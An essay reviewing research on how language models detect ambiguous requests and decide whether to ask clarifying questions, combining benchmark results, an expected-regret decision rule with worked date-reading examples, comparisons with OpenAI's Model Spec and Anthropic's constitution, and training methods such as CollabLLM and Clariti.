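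The test may make the models look worse than they are. Its prompt counts a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different entities, periods or contexts, and a strict reader could say that of almost any question. Some of AmbigQA's labels are also wrong. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) point out that AmbigQA treats "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous because the answer differed in 2014, 2016 and 2017. The tested models are also old. The paper reporting the test lists its Anthropic models as Claude 3.5 in the text and Claude 4.5 in one table, but even the later versions date from 2025.

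Su and Cardie repeated the test with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, and concluded that the passages did little to help models recognise ambiguity. Their figures support a more favourable conclusion. Several models recognised fewer of the ambiguous questions, but most wrongly called far fewer clear questions ambiguous. Discrimination between ambiguous and clear questions rose for nine of the ten models, and the average rose from 0.12 to 0.21.

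### Listing the readings

Tang and colleagues tested the second ability on 100 ambiguous questions, nearly all from AmbigQA, after correcting the labels by hand. One question was whether a red bell pepper is a fruit or a vegetable, and the answer depends on whether the terms are used as in botany or as in cooking. Most of the ambiguity in AmbigQA concerns which film, year or person the user means, so results on it apply to conventions only by analogy.

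When Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to list every answer a question could have, on average 79% of the answers it listed were correct. It listed 69% of the answers it could give reliably once someone had spelled out the reading, so it overlooked nearly a third of the readings whose answers it knew. Its list was exactly right for 35 of the 100 questions.

GPT-5.5 seldom invented readings, and its list was exactly right for 84 of 100 clear questions. The comparison with Su and Cardie's test is rough because the models and questions differ. Still, asking for a list seems a better test of whether a model has noticed an ambiguity, because a model can call any question ambiguous without finding a second answer.

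### Letting it change the response

Su and Cardie also had their ten models answer the same questions as usual. Seven of the ten asked for clarification on fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions. Claude Haiku asked most often, on 4.9% of them, but it also asked on 5.4% of the clear questions, so ambiguity apparently did not prompt its requests. With the Wikipedia passages, Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell to 2.4%, and Claude Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages made most models better at judging ambiguity but no more likely to ask about it, perhaps because having a plausible answer made asking seem unnecessary.

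The exact percentages deserve little weight. GPT-5 nano classified the responses, and its labels are inconsistent. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to clear questions as containing an answer and none as containing a refusal or a question, but it labeled only 93.4% as answers and nothing else. Su and Cardie also had the models answer directly, which may have discouraged questions. A response that named the actress in each version of *Annie* would count as a plain answer, even though it addresses the ambiguity without making the user clarify.

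Newer models ask more often, at least in difficult searches. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 211 questions, most of them in Chinese. Each question required several searches and contained one to three ambiguities. Another model played the user and supplied a clue if asked about an ambiguity. The researchers scored detection with F1, which is high only if a model asks about most of the ambiguities and asks few unnecessary questions.

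| | F1 without a reminder | F1 with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 64.5 | 75.6 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 48.9 | 68.9 |
| **Qwen3.6-Max** | 16.0 | 51.8 |
| **Average of ten models** | 45.3 | 64.9 |

The reminder said that the question might be ambiguous and that the model should ask when necessary. It raised the overall accuracy of these decisions for all ten models, so they did not simply ask more questions at random. (GPT-5.4 scored 45.1 without the reminder, but a usage filter blocked too many of its other runs.) The models evidently already had much of the ability they seemed to lack. The clearest example is Qwen3.6-Max, which asked only 0.07 questions per task without the reminder, but about 95% of those were on target.

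These scores don't distinguish noticing an ambiguity from asking about it, because Tao and colleagues credited a model with detecting an ambiguity only if it asked. They do have indirect evidence that models sometimes noticed and didn't ask. Models often searched repeatedly at an ambiguous point, then guessed. Those guesses succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 57% for guesses made without the extra searching and 93% when the model searched and then asked. Tao and colleagues infer that the models had seen several candidates and were unsure, but didn't ask. The models may also have searched longer because those points were harder.

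Models were relatively good at noticing when a question contained a factual error, probably because the search results contradicted it. They were worse at noticing when a question left out a criterion, such as which ranking to use. An unstated convention is like a missing criterion because nothing contradicts either reading. For example, 04/05 is a valid date whether it means April 5 or May 4.

### Agents that assume without saying so

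Deep research agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations, so an early misreading can waste a lot of work. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied how three junior researchers reworded their queries after an unsatisfactory report. In 176 cases, the final query contained information that the first lacked. The missing information included a limit on scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

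The researchers removed the same kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks and gave the results to three agents. GPT-5.4 mini then sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. Its labels agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own on 192 responses. The table gives the range across the three benchmarks for the vaguest queries, from which the researchers had removed every kind of information they could.

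| | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DR Tulu** | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| **GPT-5.4 with search tools** | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| **Tongyi DeepResearch** | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The researchers most often removed only the query's scope, and in those cases no agent asked for clarification more than 1.7% of the time. One query concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the original query halved. Across the tests, citations supported the reports' claims about as well as they did with the original queries, so a user who checked them would have found no sign that the agent had answered the wrong question.

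In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no recognition of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice mainly the larger gaps, which are harder to fill by guessing. If so, the result doesn't count against stating assumptions, which at least tells the user what to correct. The rates cover only queries with something missing, so they don't show how often the agents state assumptions when the query is complete.

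An agent may also fail to ask for reasons that have little to do with the model. The public version of DR Tulu treats every query as a new conversation, so if it asked a question, the user's reply would start a new conversation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AM-Bench* that how often agents ask varies more with the software around the model than with the model itself.

### People seldom ask either

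In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) looked at 100 typed conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure in the game Minecraft. The conversations contained 40 references that experts had marked as ambiguous, such as "the red end" when a row of red blocks had two ends. The builders almost never asked about these. They asked about none of the 16 that referred to objects in the game, while Llama 3.3 70B asked about five of them and smaller models asked about three at most.

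The comparison favours the models, since their instructions required a question if anything might be unclear, and the people had no such instruction. The numbers are tiny, and one person judged which questions were relevant. But the builders weren't generally reluctant to ask. They asked 182 clarification questions, often about missing details such as the colour of a block, and 218 questions to confirm what they had done.

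In many of the confirmations, the builder placed a block and then asked some version of "like that?", which is grounding in Clark's sense. This works well when a mistake takes seconds to undo. It failed at least once, when a builder told to do "the same thing on the other side" went ahead and then had to rebuild extensively. A model given the same instruction asked whether it meant a mirror image. A low rate of asking is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to notice an ambiguity, and judging by the chat logs, it is not a fault in itself. The agents that wrote long reports based on an unstated assumption are easier to criticise, because they gave the user nothing to correct until the work was finished.

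### Conventions the model has never met

All these tests assume that the model could, in principle, think of the other reading. Tang and colleagues argue that ambiguity should be defined relative to what a model knows. For a question x, they distinguish two sets of answers:

W(x) = the answers that are correct under some reading of x

M(x) = the answers y in W(x) for which P(y | x) > 0

P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and the researchers ignore negligible probabilities. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" W(x) contains Sterling Holloway, from the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson, from the 2016 film. If a model has information about only the 2016 film, its M(x) contains only Johansson.

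They propose that a model should ask when M(x) contains two or more answers, answer when it contains one, and admit that it doesn't know when M(x) is empty. This makes sense for the films. A model that doesn't know who voiced the snake in the 1967 film gains little by asking which film the user means, because it still couldn't answer if the user said 1967.

The rule works less well for conventions. For example, the insurance customer's form is dated 2026-05-04 and comes from the office that puts the day before the month. W(x) contains 4 May and 5 April, but a model that has only seen the order year, month, day has just 4 May in M(x). Under the rule, it answers without asking and gets the date wrong. A question would have solved the problem, because the user could have explained the order, which was exactly the knowledge the model lacked.

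The definition and the experiments give different results for this case. Tang and colleagues decided which answers belonged in M(x) by spelling out each reading in the question and checking whether the model answered correctly. By that test, 5 April belongs in M(x), and the model should ask. But their method for estimating M(x) starts from answers that the model lists for the original question, so it would never find 5 April. They acknowledge that the method misses readings a model can handle only when someone makes them explicit. Their evaluation also cannot show whether the rule serves users well, because they define the correct action by applying the rule.

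A model can sometimes detect an unfamiliar convention. The date 2026-25-04 would show that the office puts the day before the month, just as 13/05 shows that a writer does, but 2026-05-04 would fit either order. Similarly, a model unfamiliar with taarof will interpret "no, please, I couldn't" as an ordinary refusal. Finding only one reading is therefore weak evidence that an input has only one, especially when the input comes from a group or an office whose habits are unfamiliar to the model.

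### How often this goes wrong in practice

The largest study of real conversations suggests that misread requests are common. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from two weeks in April and May 2026. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7%. In 42.0% of those, or about 21% of all conversations, an underspecified request and the model's misreading of it compounded each other. In another 18.8% of the conversations with friction, the main cause was an underspecified request alone. Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, most often by correcting the model or supplying missing information.

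To protect privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic ran them through Clio, its analysis tool, which uses a language model to answer set questions about each one. The model first identified whether there was any friction, breakdown, difficulty or misalignment. If there was, it described the main cause in its own words and attributed it to the user, the AI or both. Clio then grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers received the groups with their sizes.

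Nobody knows how accurate these labels are. Shao and colleagues developed each question on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The model's labels agreed with theirs 56% of the time at first, and they reworded the questions until agreement reached 100%. Because they fitted the wording to those conversations, the final figure is weak evidence of accuracy on other conversations. Even if the model labeled ten new conversations correctly, its error rate could still be about one in four. A further test on 10,000 WildChat conversations showed that the labels were spread across the categories, but not whether they were correct.

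The wording of the questions matters too. Friction included "clarification loops", so a conversation where Claude asked a sensible question could count towards the 49.7%. The question about causes gave an underspecified prompt and a misinterpreted intent as examples, which may have led the model to use those terms. The model also judged each request after seeing how the conversation turned out, and almost any request looks underspecified once the user has had to correct the answer.

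Other errors run in the opposite direction. If Claude reads 04/05 as 5 April and the user doesn't notice, the conversation shows no friction. The sample also excludes Claude's coding and office agents, which can do more work on a wrong assumption before anyone sees it. The published categories don't separate an unstated convention from a missing detail, so the 42.0% doesn't measure how often Claude misread a request by assuming the wrong convention.

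## When asking is worth its cost

A model that notices two readings of an input must still decide whether to ask which one is meant. A wrong guess about a date can strand a traveller at an airport or just put a message in the wrong folder. Decision theory separates such cases by comparing the expected loss from guessing with the burden of asking.

### Expected regret

Suppose a firm that looks after holiday flats uses a model to answer its messages. A guest writes, "I've booked the flat from 04/05/2026. Please send a car to the airport that morning." The guest booked through a website whose records the firm can't see, so the model has to work out the date from the message alone. The earlier calculation from the word "flat" gave a probability of 6/7 (about 0.86) for 4 May, which leaves 1/7 (about 0.14) for 5 April.

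Let g be the reading the guest intended, P(g) its probability, and U(g, a) the payoff from taking action a when g is right. The model's best guess, a*, is the action with the highest average payoff. Its regret under a given reading is how much worse it does than the best action for that reading:

Regret(g, a*) = maxₐ U(g, a) − U(g, a*)

Expected regret is the average of this over the possible readings:

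Expected regret = Σ P(g) × Regret(g, a*)

If a car on the wrong day costs £200 and a car on the right day costs nothing extra, the best guess is 4 May. The regret from that guess is £0 if the guest meant 4 May and £200 if the guest meant 5 April. The probability that the guest meant 5 April is 1/7, so the expected regret is £200/7, or about £29.

The expected value of perfect information is how much better the model would do, on average, if it learned g before acting:

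EVPI = Σ P(g) × maxₐ U(g, a) − maxₐ Σ P(g) × U(g, a)

The first term is the average payoff when the model can pick the best action for each reading. The second is the best average payoff it can get without knowing the reading. By definition, a* achieves that second maximum, so the second term equals Σ P(g) × U(g, a*). Subtracting it inside the sum gives Σ P(g) × [maxₐ U(g, a) − U(g, a*)], which is the expected regret. In the example, a model that guesses loses £29 on average and one that knew the date would lose nothing, so knowing the date is worth £29.

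No question can be worth more than that. The model should therefore ask when expected regret exceeds the cost of asking, provided the user can answer. If there is only a probability q that they can, and an unanswered question leaves the model with the same guess as before, the condition becomes:

q × expected regret > cost of asking

Suppose a question costs £2, counting the guest's time and the delay. For the car, the model should ask, even if only one guest in ten could answer. But if the firm only wants to know which month to send a discount code, and an error costs £5, the expected regret from guessing is about £0.70, so the model should guess. At these odds, asking and guessing are equally good when an error costs about £14. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of misreading is above 1% when an error costs £200, or above 40% when it costs £5.

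When a model has to guess, it should choose the reading with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the most likely one. Suppose the guest also wants the flat cleaned before arriving. If the firm cleans it for 5 April and the guest comes on 4 May, dusting it again costs £10. If the firm cleans it for 4 May and the guest comes on 5 April, the guest finds a dirty flat and the firm refunds £200. Cleaning for 4 May, the more likely date, loses about £29 on average (1/7 × £200), while cleaning for 5 April loses about £9 (6/7 × £10). The model should still ask, because asking costs only £2, but if it can't reach the guest, it should order the cleaning for 5 April.

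### Options besides asking

A model can also act on its guess and say what it has assumed: "I've booked the car for Monday 4 May. Tell me if you meant Sunday 5 April." Suppose that reading this costs the guest £0.50 in time, that correcting a mistake costs £2, and that nine guests in ten would spot a mistake before it mattered. If an uncorrected error costs L, the expected cost is:

0.5 + 1/7 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × L)

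| | Error costs £200 | Error costs £50 | Error costs £5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guess silently** | 28.6 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| **Guess and state the assumption** | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| **Ask first** | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Each option does best in one column. For the car, stating the assumption would be better than asking only if guests caught about 96% of mistakes. The figures are invented, but they show that the choice depends mainly on how likely the user is to notice an error and how easily they can fix it. Someone who reads "Monday 4 May" in a two-line reply will probably notice if the date is wrong. An assumption stated at the top of a long research report comes too late to prevent wasted work, even if the user reads it carefully.

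When the user wants information and both answers are short, answering under each reading is better than asking. Reading two short lists of trains, for example, takes less effort than answering a question. But the amount to read grows with the number of combinations. Three unrelated ambiguities with two readings each require eight versions of the answer, although three ambiguous dates from one consistent writer require only two, because they all follow the same convention.

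A reversible first step is best when waiting is risky. If only one car is left and the guest is on a plane, the model can book it for 4 May with free cancellation and ask afterwards. The £200 error then costs little, but only if someone notices it before the cancellation deadline, so the model should still state its assumption.

### How people weigh uncertainty against cost

Statisticians have used this reasoning since the early 1960s to decide whether an experiment is worth running. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do something similar when deciding whether to ask a question.

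In the first experiment, 125 people read short scenes. In one, a customer walks into a bar and asks what drinks there are. The bar had either four drinks or eight, half of them cocktails and half soft drinks. Participants also read either that customers were equally likely to want each kind or that they almost certainly wanted one particular kind. They then chose whether to ask what the customer prefers, list everything, or list only one kind of drink.

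With eight drinks, not knowing the customer's taste multiplied the odds of asking by about five (95% interval of about 2 to 12). With four drinks, it had no reliable effect on asking but raised the odds of listing everything about sevenfold. So people covered both possibilities when that took little effort and asked when it took more.

Expected regret accounts for this pattern. In the model that Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted to the choices, listing the right kind of drink scores 1, listing the wrong kind scores 0, and listing everything scores 1 − δ, where δ is the penalty for the long answer. If ε is the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind, listing only the likelier kind has an expected regret of ε. Listing everything has a regret of δ whatever the customer wants. The bartender chooses the better option, so the expected regret is the smaller of ε and δ. The table uses the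 average fitted values.

| | Chance of the less likely taste (ε) | Cost of listing everything (δ) | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four drinks, taste known** | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| **Four drinks, taste unknown** | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| **Eight drinks, taste known** | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| **Eight drinks, taste unknown** | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With four drinks, uncertainty makes no difference, because the bartender can always fall back on the full list. In the model, asking becomes more probable as expected regret rises, and the threshold above which asking is more likely than not came out at 0.18. Only the last row has an expected regret clearly above that. This threshold serves as the cost of asking, although the experiments never varied that cost to check.

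The model predicted people's choices better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the cost of the long answer, but it failed to explain some of their choices. For instance, when participants didn't know what the customer wanted but still offered only one kind of drink, they tended to pick the kind the scene had mentioned last.

The second experiment used instructions instead of questions. The 118 participants who passed the attention checks imagined scenes such as a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets and a friend who says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to open a particular cabinet, ask which one the pots were in, or do something less helpful. Depending on the scene, a mistake could be trivial, like opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

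Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points when there were two options instead of one, but a third option made no difference. Ratings for asking therefore did not rise steadily with uncertainty, as one might expect. A blind guess is wrong half the time with two options and two thirds of the time with three, so expected regret grows by a third. Ratings for acting directly did keep falling, by about 26 points with the second option and 8 more with the third.

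Tsvilodub and colleagues take this to mean that people decide in two stages. They first judge whether they know enough to act, and almost any doubt may be enough to make them consider asking. They weigh one action against another only if they don't ask. This is plausible, but the experiment went straight from no chance of error to a 50% chance, which may have been far above most people's threshold. So it can't show whether people would ask about a date they were 86% sure of.

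The steady decline in direct action is also weaker evidence of hesitation than it seems. Participants who fully intended to open a cabinet had to split their rating among two or three sliders, which a pie chart on the screen showed as shares of a whole. The average rating for each cabinet would then fall even if nobody had become more hesitant.

More serious mistakes raised the ratings for asking by only about 4 points and lowered those for acting by about 7. Those effects are small, given how much worse a demolished door is than a mistake with a cabinet. One reason may be that participants only had to move a slider, and asking kept nobody waiting. The increase in asking came mostly from questions about which object the speaker meant. For questions about how or when to do something, the effect pointed the same way but narrowly failed the researchers' test of reliability. The "when" questions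 are the closest match to the guest's date.

### Objections to the rule

Users get tired of questions, which the rule can account for by raising the cost of asking with each question. If the first question cost £2 and each later one cost twice as much as the one before, the fifth would cost £32, more than the £29 it could save. A model should therefore ask the question with the highest expected regret first and make assumptions about the minor ones.

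Tired users also give worse answers. Suppose the model asks "Shall I book the car for 4 May?" and half of all guests say yes regardless. Of the one guest in seven who meant 5 April, half will approve the wrong date, and their agreement will make the error look authorised. The question "Is that Monday 4 May or Sunday 5 April?" takes no longer to read, and guests can't answer it by just saying yes.

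Asking a question can also make the asker look incompetent. Tsvilodub and colleagues mention this drawback, giving the example of someone who hesitates to question a superior, but they did not test it. A programmer who asks how to kill a process will think less of an assistant that asks whether the process is a person, and may also feel accused. The rule already discourages that question, because the sinister reading is so improbable that asking would gain almost nothing.

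Deciding whether to ask is harder when the unlikely reading would be disastrous. The new colleague who received the joke about deleting the backups might have felt foolish asking whether the engineer was serious, but a moment's embarrassment is minor compared with losing the backups. The colleague could also have reduced the embarrassment by asking about the task instead of the tone, such as which backups to delete first.

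The calculation uses the model's probabilities, which may be wrong. A model is well calibrated if the readings it gives a probability of 0.86 are right 86% of the time. Moderate errors often do no harm because they don't change the decision. If the true chance that the guest meant 5 April were 0.3 instead of 0.14, the model should still ask about the car and guess about the discount code. Overconfidence is much more dangerous when the model is nearly certain. A model that puts the chance of misreading at one in a thousand calculates an expected regret of 0.2 for the car and doesn't ask. If the true chance is one in fifty, the expected regret is 4 and the model should have asked.

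In the extreme case, the model has never thought of a reading, so it gives that reading a probability of zero. The reading then adds nothing to expected regret, however much is at stake. The insurance form dated in the order year, day, month would cause this failure. A partial remedy is that before any action it can't undo, the model assumes at least a 1% chance that it has misread the input. If a question costs £2, it would then ask whenever a mistake could cost more than £200. This minimum doesn't identify the missing reading, but the model can restate its plan in full ("I'll treat this form as dated 4 May 2026") so that the user can object.

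Some users don't know which convention applies. A tenant who forwards a landlord's demand for payment "by 04/05/2026" may have no idea how the landlord writes dates. If the tenant says so, only the time spent asking is lost, and the model can suggest asking the landlord, or paying by the earlier date if the money is available. A confident wrong answer is worse, because the model will act on it without further checks.

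The wording of the question matters too, since people who have only ever used one date order may not know that others exist. "Do you write the day first?" could puzzle the guest with the flat, but they would know whether they are travelling on a Monday in May or a Sunday in April.

The most serious objection is that the payoffs are hard to compare. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not apply their model to the second experiment because they saw no obvious common scale for an overlong answer, which wastes time, and a broken door, which may be beyond repair. The examples above hide the same difficulty by measuring everything in pounds. A model can't know how much a missed flight would matter to a particular guest, but it rarely needs to. In the example, it only has to judge whether the mistake would be more than seven times as bad as asking, and for most requests the answer is obvious.

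### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, October version) is a public document on how the company's models should behave. It tells a model that is unsure what a user wants to give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, and to state assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. The model should presume that users want roughly what an average reasonable person would want, and so avoid trivial questions. When it acts on a user's behalf, it should be more cautious and minimise the expected loss from irreversible misunderstandings. This is close to saying that the model should minimise expected regret, with extra weight on permanent losses.

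Two of its examples show alternatives to simply asking. In one, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails and cancel unread newsletters. The recommended reply offers to archive the emails instead, and to show a list before unsubscribing from anything. In the other, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. The model lists its assumptions in one message, including direct flights, three hotel nights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for a single approval. OpenAI also warns that if a model seeks confirmation for every trivial action, users may get into the habit of approving everything. That habit makes the yes-or-no question about the car unreliable.

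OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. The new version discusses the letter and spirit of instructions at greater length. If a question is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities where it can, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative.

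The new version also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". One of its examples is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the possibility, but the decision remains the user's. This is a different kind of check from a clarification question. Nobody doubts what "send it" means, and the model is asking whether the user wants to go through with it. Expected regret as defined above covers only doubts about meaning. A model that treated every choice it disliked as an ambiguity could use the same formula to justify endless interference.

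KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on context such as past conversations and saved notes. Under that section, a model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and it should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred. For example, if a user in Leeds once asked for a letter with the date in American format, that does not change how the model should read dates in the user's own messages. Preferences that a model infers from context can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.

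When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. KIberblick gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. Checking is worthwhile even if only one change in a hundred is fraudulent, because paying a £1,000 bill without asking would then have an expected regret of £10, five times the cost of the question.

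That example is also easy, because nearly any plausible figures would favour checking the bank details. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are like this, with several considerations already settling the answer, so they teach little about difficult cases. The decision is much closer for a date with a 14% chance of being misread, where a mistake would cost £15, and "as needed" leaves that decision to the model's judgement. The new version also lets users override the section on side effects, which was previously one of the rules nobody could change.

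Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. One example is GPT-5.4, which usually neither asked a question nor stated an assumption when given the vaguest queries in the tests of research agents.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Giving only one word to someone who wants a word that means "happy" would be too literal, because they may like several to choose from. Changing the argument of an essay would be too liberal if the user wants it to flow better, because they probably don't want the content changed. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a numerical threshold for asking. Both example misreadings are easy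 to correct, so stating an assumption would work as well as asking a question.

The constitution also separates sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both parties know does not directly express the speaker's own view, such as a line in a persuasive essay that the user requested. Anthropic's honesty standards apply only to sincere assertions. To apply this rule to what it writes, Claude has to read the request correctly, because an assertion is performative only if the user also knows that it doesn't directly express Claude's own view.

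Suppose a user types, "Tell me my business plan is brilliant." The user may want a mock pep talk before a meeting, in which case lavish praise deceives nobody. Or the user may want reassurance about a plan that will lose money, and will believe the praise. Asking which is meant would spoil the pep talk and might embarrass a user who wants reassurance. Claude can serve both kinds of user by giving the pep talk, labelling it as one, and adding a frank sentence about the weakest part of the plan.

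## Getting models to ask at the right moment

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to ask when a request is unclear, but ordinary preference training pushes models towards answering. The judge comparing two replies normally doesn't see what happens afterwards, so "Is that Monday 4 May or Sunday 5 April?" looks like a delay compared with "I've booked the car for Monday 4 May", which looks like finished work.

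Majority votes make the problem worse. Suppose seven judges each imagine being the guest who wrote 04/05, and six of them mean 4 May. Those six prefer a correct answer, one that assumes 4 May, to a question. The seventh, who meant 5 April, prefers the question, but a majority vote discards that preference. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that such comparisons explain why models tend to assume one reading of an ambiguous request. In the preference data that Shaikh and colleagues examined, questions were more common in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones, which fits this explanation.

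### Judging a reply by what follows it

One remedy is to let the conversation continue before anyone judges the reply:

1. The model writes several replies to a message. Some ask a question and others answer directly.
2. A user, real or simulated, answers each question according to what they meant.
3. The model uses that information to give its final answer.
4. The judge scores the final answer, and the reply that began the exchange receives that score.
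5. The developer trains the model towards the first replies with the highest scores.

Zhang and colleagues score each reply by the share of users who end up with the right answer. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins because it saves the user a turn. For the seven guests, the method selects a question only when the date is ambiguous.

| | Right date after a direct answer | Right date after a question | Preferred reply |
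|---|---|---|---|
| **"04/05/2026"** | 6 of 7 guests | 7 of 7 guests | Question |
| **"13/05/2026"** | 7 of 7 guests | 7 of 7 guests | Direct answer |

The tie-break is the only penalty for asking. If 999 out of 1,000 guests meant 4 May, the question would still be chosen, although it would interrupt 999 people to help one. The expected-regret rule would reject that question unless the mistake were very serious.

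The idea of valuing a question by its results is older than ChatGPT. In 2018, Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé ranked clarification questions by the expected value of perfect information. In 2024, Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues had a model ask simulated users with different personas questions, then trained it on the ones that most helped it find the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on three small open models, using AmbigQA. They first made the models ask a question every time. Models trained with the method scored 33 to 37 out of 100 on giving each simulated user the answer they wanted, compared with 28 to 31 after training with an ordinary reward model. So the method taught the models to ask better questions.

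It was much less successful at teaching them when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so about 56% of the time. Its choices matched the annotators' labels of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. It was somewhat better at recognising when a direct answer would be correct, at 62% compared with 55% for random choices.

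### Training with simulated users

Training of this kind needs thousands of conversations, each with several possible continuations, so developers usually have a second model play the user. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give the simulated user a hidden goal, such as an article it wants to write, and let the conversation run for a few turns. The reward for a reply m is the average score of the conversations that could follow it:

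reward(m) = average over futures f of R(h, m, f)

Here h is the conversation so far and f is one simulated continuation. The score R has three parts:

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The token count measures how much the user has to read and write, λ is the penalty per token, and interactivity is a rating between 0 and 1 from a judge model. Leaving interactivity aside, a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than the penalty for the tokens it adds. If λ is 0.001 and a question and its answer add 60 tokens, the penalty is 0.06. Asking the guest about 04/05 raises the chance of success by 0.14, so the question is worth asking. It would not be if the chance of misreading the date were only 0.03. The result is the same whether a mistake costs £5 or £200, unless the developer builds the stakes into the measure of success.

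Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way. One version solved 16.5% of a set of hard maths problems by the end of the conversation, compared with 11.0% for the original model. Instructing the original model to ask questions raised its score to 12.5%, but it sometimes asked unnecessary ones. Ratings for interactivity rose much more, doubling from 0.46 to 0.92 in a document-writing task, which is unsurprising because the reward included interactivity.

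The best evidence comes from 201 people who wrote documents with either the trained model or an ordinary one. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4% less time. Results from real people matter because simulated users are unusually good at answering questions. They know what they want, are always available and don't get tired. A simulated guest who always reads the question will never approve the wrong date by typing "yes" without looking. A model trained only with such users will learn to rely too much on its questions. To teach a model about dates, a developer would need simulated users who write them in both orders, including some who don't know another order exists.

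### What a coding agent should ask about

A user can reject a wrong answer in a chat. But an agent that edits files or sends payments acts on its reading of a request before the user sees the result, and its later steps depend on the earlier ones. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The agent may have carried out each action perfectly, but if it had sent the report, other people might have made decisions based on the wrong months.

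Researchers have mostly studied such agents in programming, where tests can check the finished work. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which missing information does the most harm. They had GPT-5 rewrite real bug reports and feature requests with some kinds of information left out. On 700 of the shortened requests, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

They then estimated the importance of each kind of information using Shapley values. This method considers every order of adding the missing kinds back and averages how much each kind changes the predicted chance of success. Error messages and other evidence of what went wrong accounted for 34% of the total, details of how to make the fix for 18%, software versions for 16%, and a description of the desired behaviour for only 11%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this ranking is tentative.

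A question about important information is still useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the original request contained the answer and the shortened one did not. A question like "Which Python version?" meets this standard, while "What is the middleware execution order?" concerns something most users never see.

The researchers turned these findings into a reward with four equal parts. The model earns credit for questions that the request hasn't already answered, that aren't generic or repetitive, that the user can answer, and that concern important information. A set of questions that fails one of these tests earns nothing for the later ones. They used the reward to train a small model, Clariti, which questions a simulated user before a separate agent writes the code. The table shows the results on 250 requests.

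| | Requests solved | Questions per request |
|---|---|---|
| **No questions** | 22.4% | 0 |
| **Clariti before reinforcement learning** | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| **Clariti without the reward for answerable questions** | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| **Clariti without the reward for important information** | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| **Clariti with the full reward** | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| **GPT-5** | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| **Original request, nothing removed** | 41.6% | – |

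Clariti solved only three more requests than GPT-5, so its main advantage was asking 41% fewer questions. Both models still wasted many questions, since only about 37% of them were answerable. Removing the reward for answerable questions lowered Clariti's success rate by 12 points, but it lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%. That drop seems too small to explain the whole loss, so this part of the reward may have helped in another way too.

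### How well current agents ask

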